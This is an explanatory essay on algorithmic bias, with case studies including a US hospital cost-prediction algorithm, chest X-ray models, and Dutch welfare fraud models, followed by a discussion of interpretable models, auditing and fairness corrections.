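Researchers can test a medical program more thoroughly than hiring software because diagnoses and test results show how ill the unselected patients were. One program predicted what its developer intended it to predict, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients, but these records showed that it still gave sick Black patients less help.

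### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems offer extra care, such as more frequent contact with nurses, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one that affected millions of people. It used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

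The researchers had the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one teaching hospital. They found that Black and white patients with the same predicted-cost score went on to cost about the same. But at the score that automatically qualified someone for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,800 less per patient each year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $8,000. A program that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second person lower, although she may need the help more.

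Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem, because the program selected Black patients more often than white patients. Black people made up about 12% of the patients and 17.7% of those above the cut-off. But they were also sicker on average, and should have had an even larger share of the places. To estimate how large, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

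The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not a retrained program. When the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label nearly doubled their share but left it well below the simulated figure.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The developer's national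 data largely resolve that concern for this algorithm, but not for its competitors' algorithms.

Later researchers have used the case to test other remedies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the less biased label from only 1,024 patients' records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when the label is a flawed substitute for what the hospital cares about, adding more information about each patient can improve predictions of cost but worsen predictions of need.

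### Missed disease in chest X-rays

A model that reads X-rays learns from images that doctors have interpreted, so its labels are at least about illness. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained such models on three large public collections and on a combined one. They measured how often the models gave the label "no finding" to someone who had a disease. This mistake could be dangerous if a hospital used the model to decide whose scan a doctor reads first, because a sick patient would go to the back of the queue.

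The models made this mistake more often with women, Black patients and low-income patients. As in *Gender Shades*, it was even more common among people in two such groups, like Hispanic women.

Newer models have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study, tested models that learn from images paired with text instead of from a fixed list of diagnoses. In the largest image collection, the share of sick patients whom the model classified as healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

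The 2025 study also found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. If young people's X-rays are more often normal, part of the gap in missed disease may come from different base rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. The missed diagnoses are real either way, but a hospital would need to know the cause to choose a remedy. A lower threshold for some groups could help if base rates are responsible, whereas a model that reads some people's images badly needs better data.

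The labels are another weakness because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists missed a disease more often in one group, the test would have counted the model as correct when it missed the same cases.

### Race in the scan

Hospitals can't easily prevent such bias by withholding race from a model that analyses medical images, because the model can infer race from the images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms in which doctors can't see it. Given two X-rays, one from a patient of a particular race and one from someone else, the models told them apart 91–99% of the time, depending on the collection, compared with 81% for mammograms.

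The researchers tried to find out what the models were using to predict race. Body-mass index predicted it barely better than chance, and differences in disease and breast density explained little more. The models could still predict race from images filtered until an expert could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

Results from other kinds of medical data are more mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could tell age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and did worse on videos from another institution. They appeared to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups, not on anything in the heart specific to race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Blood oxygen, a common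 vital sign, is measured with a clip-on sensor that tends to read too high on dark skin, so the sensor's errors may help models predict race.

These results strongly support the prediction that blinding fails, in the sense that deleting the race column doesn't remove the information about race. They don't show that a diagnostic model uses that information. Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to predict race, and a model trained to detect pneumonia may not learn to do so.

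### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

People generally want to be selected by a hospital's program, but not by a welfare fraud program, which flags them as possible fraudsters. In the Netherlands, one such program became part of a scandal that brought down the government.

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for the poorest families. The tax office pays this benefit in advance and works out the final amount later. In 2013 it began using a risk model to decide which applications its staff should check by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model compared each application with past ones that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each application on several dozen risk factors, and officials checked those with the highest total scores without being told why they had been selected.

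One factor in the Dutch tax office's model was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch received higher scores. The government argued that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this, since the model scored people differently depending on whether they had Dutch nationality. Critics such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky had worried about programs that would work out a person's origins from an address, but the tax office gave its program citizenship data directly.

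When the model selected a family, the tax office suspended the family's payments until an official had reviewed the case. Officials could label parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare bill, and reclaim everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families had to repay more because they had received more. When the office reclaimed more than €3,000 from someone it had labelled a fraudster, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

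The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By the middle of that year, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud.

The model contributed less to the harm than summaries of the affair often suggest. It didn't determine who was entitled to the benefit or set the penalties. If it had picked applications by lottery, the same rules would have ruined the families it picked, although fewer of them would have been foreign. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. In *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role is unclear.

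Officials also singled out foreigners without using the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Staff called one set of Caribbean families an "Antillean nest". In July 2020, the data protection authority concluded that the tax office had used dual nationality both to assess claims and to look for organised fraud, and that the whole system was discriminatory (Associated Press, 2020). It later fined the office €2.7 million (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families*, 2021). The office also had a financial motive to be harsh, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its new methods.

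The all-or-nothing repayments came from how officials read the law. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argues in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) that the law never required them. In his view, the tax office could have asked for less, and the highest administrative court could have refused to approve demands so disproportionate to the mistakes. An inquiry by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found that the house's own members had neglected their duty as lawmakers and pushed for a hard line on fraud.

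### Inside Rotterdam's model

Outsiders have rarely been able to examine a fraud model directly. Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years asking European governments for their models, and in 2022 Rotterdam handed over the one it had used to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients. The city withheld the training data but sent charts of the data, and the journalists found that the charts' source code contained the training records, without names.

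The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which the city used from 2017 to 2021. The city carried out an average of about 1,000 investigations a year of people at the top of the list. Some involved home visits in which investigators reportedly went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person. These did not include race or place of birth, but about 20 concerned language. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' opinions, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a story by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED. The city converted every written comment to a 1 and every blank to a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Half the people in the data had a "0" for their native language, and the city didn't know what that meant.

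To measure the effect of a single trait, the journalists made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to score above the cut-off. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. When the journalists made everyone a migrant mother in one copy and a single Dutch man in the other, the mothers were more than five times as likely to score above the cut-off.

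The story also describes a typical 30-year-old man, who ranked 16,815th on a list where investigations began at around 27,000. Changing his sex to female raised his rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children raised it by another 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. Together, these changes brought him to 28,717.

These tests show which facts raised a score, but not whether the higher scores were mistaken. The city refused to say which people in the data had broken the rules, so the journalists couldn't compare error rates. Some of the groups with high scores may have broken the rules more often. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scorers, so the pattern was not a uniform penalty for foreign languages.

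There are still good reasons to distrust the scores. Age affected them most, and young people scored highest, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The label also did not distinguish honest mistakes on forms from deliberate fraud, and people who struggle with Dutch may well make more of these mistakes.

The way Rotterdam chose people to investigate could also have created false patterns. Suppose that men and women break the rules equally often, and that investigators find a violation in 60% of the cases that begin with a tip and 20% of those they pick at random. If 80% of the women in the data but only 20% of the men were investigated because of tips, and the rest were picked at random, the records would show violations by 52% of the women and 28% of the men. A model trained on those records would rate women as riskier.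 Rotterdam combined tips, random checks and investigations of particular groups, and it also trained later versions of its model on people whom earlier versions had selected. That could have produced the predicted feedback loop, though no one has measured whether it did.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found violations among about 21% of recipients, so about 32 of every 100 people the model picked would have broken a rule, and the other 68 would have been investigated despite breaking none. Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in AI ethics, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is slightly too harsh, but the improvement was small for a system that used so much private information.

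Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results, according to the Pulitzer Center. The city said it had changed the inputs four times but failed to remove the bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. Guo and Geiger (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures.

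When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's decision. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators while catching more errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

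The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can follow and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it only 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

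The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to their objections, but in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

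It then tested the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended on the measure.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Not Dutch |
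|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The measures give different results because the base rates differed. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others warranted investigation, according to the people who labelled them, though the city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation.

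Amsterdam chose the second row as its standard because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, reweighting past cases by the applicant's nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

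The correction widened the gap in how reliable a flag was for Dutch and foreign applicants. Full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared worse. Lighthouse Reports says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed. That is slightly too strong, because a better model can sometimes improve several measures even if it can't satisfy them all. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing the average for migrants could leave hidden unfairness towards smaller groups, such as migrant women. The result for parents shows that his general concern was justified.

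In mid-2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men.

The excess flags are fairly easy to explain. More than half the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. A higher threshold would probably have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, causing a correction fitted to the old data to overshoot. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women,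 chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model, but they couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers. During development, Amsterdam had also tested the caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city promised a report on these human biases but has postponed it several times. The national debate over such models continues, and on 8 May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

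## Would a transparent model have prevented the harm?

A transparent model would often have shown people why the harm occurred without preventing it. Amsterdam's developers chose a model that people could understand, and it still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had predicted only that an auditor might find the cause of a bias in a decision tree but probably not in a complicated neural network. The evidence mostly supports this prediction, but in many of the known cases secrecy was a bigger obstacle than complexity.

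### The argument for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use "interpretable" models, such as a points table or a short list of rules, for decisions that can badly hurt someone.

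Rudin's main example is an alternative to COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS searched the Broward County data for the list of if-then rules that made the fewest mistakes, with a penalty for every extra rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates in Broward were similar to those of COMPAS.

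Rudin thinks readable models also improve decisions. A judge has to combine a risk score with whatever the score leaves out, and many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Readable models help developers too. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed errors in the data.

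She suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Companies have little reason to do either voluntarily, since it is hard to charge for a three-line model that anyone can copy.

### What the secrecy of COMPAS did

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue that COMPAS's secrecy harmed people whether or not the program was racially biased. Glenn Rodríguez lost his bid for parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only afterwards, and because the formula was secret, he couldn't show that it had changed his score.

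Such mistakes are probably common. If staff enter 137 answers and get 1% of them wrong at random, about 75% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a rule that needs only three facts. But most mistakes on the long form would hardly matter, while a mistake in one of three facts could easily change the result. In California, which used a simple, public scoring system, someone entered too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history. The court released him, and according to Rudin and colleagues, he murdered a bystander before his trial. A public formula lets people find such an error, but only if someone checks.

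Secrecy also misled researchers. Northpointe's guide describes the score as a weighted sum in which age has a fixed weight, so among people with the lowest possible risk on everything else, each extra year should lower the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50. ProPublica's regression had assumed a linear effect of age, and ProPublica concluded from it that race affected the score even among people with similar records. Black defendants in Broward were younger than white ones (the median ages were 27 and 33), so an error about age could look like an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect, adding race barely helped to predict the rest of the score.

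The reconstruction of COMPAS in "The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" can't be confirmed without the formula, and it doesn't affect ProPublica's simpler finding that false positive rates differed by race. The paper shows that transparency would not have removed that difference. It tests a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else, and the false positive rate is still about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Anyone can see where this rule's gap comes from and argue about whether courts should punish youth, but seeing the rule doesn't change who goes to jail.

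### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must predict less accurately than complex ones, at least for tabular data, meaning records laid out in rows and columns with meaningful facts such as age or income. If she is right, insisting on simple models for such data would not lead to more bad loans and missed diagnoses, which is the usual objection. In a 2018 contest, Fair Isaac asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes.

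*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that when chance plays a large part in an outcome, many different models perform about equally well, and a simple one is likely to be among them. For example, one of two 25-year-olds with identical files may be arrested and the other not, by chance, and no model can predict both outcomes correctly. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concedes that the argument may not hold to the same extent when chance plays little part.

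The simplest models do less well in broad comparisons. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) rates methods on tabular data using Elo, the chess rating system. Its top entry scored 1,569, while the best linear model, which gives each input a fixed weight, scored 919. Those ratings imply that the top entry would beat the linear model about 98% of the time. Complex models have also improved since Rudin wrote. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), models already trained on many other tables now frequently beat the previous favourites on small and medium-sized datasets.

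*XNNTab* (2025) compares how well black-box and interpretable methods perform on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Boosted trees, a black-box method that adds up many small decision trees, beat the better of two traditional readable methods by 0.015 to 0.036 on four datasets and by 0.042, 0.098 and 0.190 on the other three. The paper's own interpretable network came within about 0.02 of the boosted trees on six of the seven datasets, though its designers ran the comparison.

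Some newer methods are readable only in a loose sense. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one that makes every prediction a weighted average of past cases and shows the weights. It came within 0.2% of a black box's accuracy on 55 datasets. A borrower who was refused a loan could learn which past customers counted against her, but not why the model treated them as similar to her.

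So Rudin is probably right about rearrest and often about credit, where chance limits the accuracy of every method. Her claim is weaker as a general rule, and a lender can find out whether it holds only by building both kinds of model. For images, which are harder still, Rudin points to networks that classify a photograph of a bird by matching parts of it to parts of training photographs, with little loss of accuracy. This probably wouldn't help much with models that detect race in X-rays, since doctors can't see race in the matching parts either.

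### Where people could already read the rule

At St George's, staff who knew about the program's penalties didn't report them. Officials at the Dutch tax office could see that their model used citizenship, and it was no secret that the hospital program predicted cost. In all three cases someone could have known enough to object, but no one had both the motive and the authority to do so.

Investigators have also found a great deal of bias without seeing inside the models. ProPublica needed only scores and arrest records, and *Gender Shades* needed only photographs and the programs' answers. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a case with even less access. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only tables counting the childcare-benefit model's past decisions by group. It couldn't run the model or see anyone's file, yet its analysis served in legal proceedings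 as evidence of indirect discrimination.

A system's outputs can show a gap between groups but often not its cause, as in Sweeney's study of Google's advertisements. The prediction about opacity holds up well in such cases.

### Explanations after the fact

Companies that want to keep a black box can use a second program to explain it. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one decision at a time and only need to be able to run the black box.

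LIME takes one applicant's file, makes many copies with randomly altered facts, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The facts with the largest weights in that sum become the explanation.

SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the facts about that applicant. Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 20%. Filling in only this applicant's missed payment raises it to 30%, filling in only her low income raises it to 24%, and filling in both raises it to 44%. The missed payment adds 10 points if it goes in first and 20 if it goes in second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 15. Low income gets 9, and together they account for the 24 points. With many facts there are too many orders to try, so the program estimates the averages from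 a sample of them.

Rudin objects that explanations of a black-box model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. An explanation can also match the model's results for the wrong reasons. Because age and criminal record correlate with race, an explanation could attribute a person's high risk score to race even if the model never used race.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit both methods. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP test seldom look like real people's files, so a program can learn to tell the two apart. The researchers built a classifier that used only race when it received a real file and only a harmless, made-up fact when it received an altered copy. On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked the harmless fact first for every defendant tested. SHAP did better,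 but it still failed to rank race first for 84% of them. On real files, the version built to fool LIME followed race every time, and the version built to fool SHAP did so 91% of the time.

This is a serious problem for a regulator who relies on explanations. It hardly affects one who compares decisions, because the classifier put Black defendants in one class and everyone else in the other, and a simple count by race would have shown that.

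*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) studied a subtler deception, in which a company presents a fair-looking rule as the explanation of an unfair model. Their program searches for short rule lists that agree with the black box as often as possible while keeping the gap between groups as small as possible. When the task was to predict high incomes from census data, the black box had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The program found a rule list that agreed with 91% of the black box's decisions and had a gap of less than 6 points. On ProPublica's data, it found a list with a racial gap of 8 points, compared with the black box's 17, but the list matched only 75% of the decisions, which might have made a careful auditor suspicious.

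As with the St George's program, a rule's high agreement with human decisions proves little about whether it has the same gap between groups. If a bank approves 30 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, the gap is 20 percentage points. A rule that refuses five more of the men and approves five more of the women agrees with the bank 90% of the time and has no gap.

A misleading explanation is easier to produce when decisions are explained to one person at a time, because it has to fit only that person's case and a few similar ones. For every rejected woman they tested in the census data, Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that gave her the same result and showed no gap between men and women among similar people. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found that such explanations can also fit new cases, which makes them harder to detect.

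### What an investigator needs to see

How much access an investigator should get depends on the question. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats permission to run the system and see its outputs as the minimum. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for more, including access to the model's internals, its code and data, and the developer's test results.

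| Question | What the investigator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups get different decisions? | The decisions and each person's group | Facebook's job advertisements |
| Do groups suffer different errors? | Also, what later happened to each person | COMPAS |
| Which facts change a score? | Permission to run altered files | Rotterdam's welfare model |
| Did the model learn from an unsuitable label? | The training data, and an account of where the label came from | The hospital cost program |
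| Is one person's score correct? | The formula and the answers entered | Glenn Rodríguez |
| Are the company's answers genuine? | Internals, or test cases with known answers | Fairness audits that a company can anticipate |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied the first and last of these questions. They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained auditing programs to estimate the gaps. Giving the larger auditing programs more of a classifier's outputs, up to 100, cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Giving them its internal calculations cut the error by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

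The result reversed when a dishonest company passed off the classifier's answer about one person as its answer about another. Auditing programs that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting the swap. Programs that saw the scores and internals did better, but were still far from perfect on average. These classifiers had only five inputs, so the numbers may not carry over to a real lender's system.

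*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) points out that a company that knows it is facing an audit may need to change very few answers to mislead the auditor. The auditor can guard against this by including cases whose true answers she already knows. If the company changes 10% of its answers at random and she has 30 such cases, she has a 96% chance of catching at least one change.

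Honest companies can mislead auditors too, by handing over poor data. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one of which predicted reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. When the true racial gap was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500 showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. Leaving out one important fact could hide a large gap. Artificial records, which some organisations share instead of real ones to protect privacy, consistently made gaps look smaller. Simple tables of counts with a little random noise added worked much better if they covered at least 5,000 people.

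Investigators can't get much of the information in the table for the largest AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators "rarely — if ever" get the training data or internals of the leading developers' models. A bank that used one of these models to judge loans could give an auditor its decisions and repayment records, which would be enough to look for a gap among the people it lent to. But if she found one, the bank probably couldn't tell her what the model had learned from.

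## Do technical corrections work?

Once developers have measured a gap between groups, they can usually shrink it, and in several real projects accuracy barely fell when they did. Corrections are less dependable when the model is applied to new people, and a correction that works for one cause of bias can be useless against another. Developers can correct the training data, the training itself, or the decisions based on the finished scores.

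### Changing the data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called reweighing. It keeps every past case and every label but makes some cases count more than others in training:

weight = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

The product in the numerator is how common a combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the two-district bank, where officers had approved 70% of group A and 50% of an equally qualified group B, the weights are as follows.

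| | Share of cases if unrelated | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 30% | 35% | 0.857 |
| A, rejected | 20% | 15% | 1.333 |
| B, approved | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| B, rejected | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |

In district X, the officers approved 70 members of A and 200 of B. These now count as 70 × 0.857 + 200 × 1.2 = 300 approvals out of 500, so the district's score rises from 0.54 to 0.6. The score elsewhere falls from 0.66 to 0.6, so the model now gives everyone the same answer, whatever the threshold.

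Reweighing works perfectly here because the officers judged people by group, not by district. Suppose they had instead approved 70% of applicants outside X and 50% inside it, regardless of group. Reweighing would then move the scores only to about 0.67 and 0.53. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would still approve 80% of A and 20% of B.

Kamiran and Calders tested several such methods on census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary decision tree's rate of high-income predictions was 16.5 percentage points higher for men than for women, and deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. A variant of reweighing that duplicates some borderline cases and drops others reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. Deleting the column helped more on Dutch census data, where it cut the gap from 35 points to 18.

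Developers can also replace the label, as the hospital researchers did when they predicted illness instead of cost. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from tax audits. Models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than models that predicted only whether there was fraud.

### Changing the training

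A training algorithm normally searches for the rule with the smallest error. A fairness constraint restricts the search to rules whose gap between groups is below some limit. Alternatively, the developer can add a penalty, so that the algorithm minimizes

error + λ × gap

Suppose one rule is wrong 15% of the time and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another is wrong 16% of the time and has a gap of 8 points. The second rule's error rate is 1 point higher and its gap is 12 points smaller, so the algorithm selects it when λ, the weight on the gap, is above 1/12. Choosing λ means deciding how many extra mistakes to accept for a smaller gap, which is not a technical question.

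### Changing the decisions

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own score threshold. Under one possible goal, "equal opportunity", people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. A stricter goal, "equalized odds", also requires this for people who would default. One threshold per group usually can't achieve that, so the lender sets two for each group and randomly chooses which applicants scoring between them to approve.

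The researchers estimated what this would cost a lender, using the credit records that the Federal Reserve Board had studied. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

| Rule | What is equal between groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who would repay | 92.8% |
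| Equalized odds | The same, and approval rate among people who would default | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | Approval rate among all applicants | 69.8% |

Hardt and colleagues prefer equal opportunity partly because it makes the lender bear the cost of bad predictions, which the lender can reduce by collecting better data. With a single threshold, reliable borrowers in a poorly understood group are denied loans, and the lender has little reason to learn more about them.

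Both of their goals count a prediction as correct when it matches the recorded label, so a program that exactly copied the bank's prejudiced officers would satisfy both. Reweighing is the better remedy when the labels reflect prejudice. But if the labels are accurate and the groups repay at different rates, reweighing removes a real difference and makes the predictions worse.

A developer therefore needs to know why the gap exists, but Hardt and colleagues prove that the statistics may not reveal the reason. They construct two imaginary worlds in which scores, outcomes and group memberships have exactly the same statistical pattern. In the first, the best score adds points for belonging to a group. In the second, it measures only wealth, which determines repayment and differs between the groups. The same correction removes an adjustment for group membership in the first world and introduces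 one in the second.

### What corrections cost in practice

The best evidence that corrections can work with little loss of accuracy comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They had worked with a Kansas county to choose 500 people at a time for mental-health outreach, with San Jose to choose apartment buildings for safety inspections, and with El Salvador's education ministry to find students likely to drop out. They added a fourth case using public data on teachers' fundraising appeals.

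Among people who would return to jail in Kansas, the uncorrected models identified a 40–100% larger share of white people than of Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group to equalize these shares, then tested them on people from a later period. The gap nearly disappeared. In all four cases, the share of selected people or buildings that had the predicted problem changed by no more than one percentage point.

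They suggest that this lost little accuracy because places were scarce. Suppose a program has 500 places and moves 30 of them from people with a 40% chance of needing help to people with a 38% chance. It loses 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 correct choices, or about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A lender that lowers its threshold makes additional loans on which it expects to lose money, rather than only swapping similar people, so Hardt and colleagues' larger costs don't contradict this result. Rodolfa and colleagues also expect a larger loss of accuracy where a model predicts much worse for one group than for another.

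### Choosing among equally accurate models

Sometimes a developer can reduce a gap without changing the method, because many models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 40 of each would repay. One model wrongly refuses 2 men and 14 women, and another wrongly refuses 8 of each. Each model also wrongly approves 2 men and 2 women. Both therefore make 20 mistakes, but the first approves 40 men and 28 women, while the second approves 34 of each.

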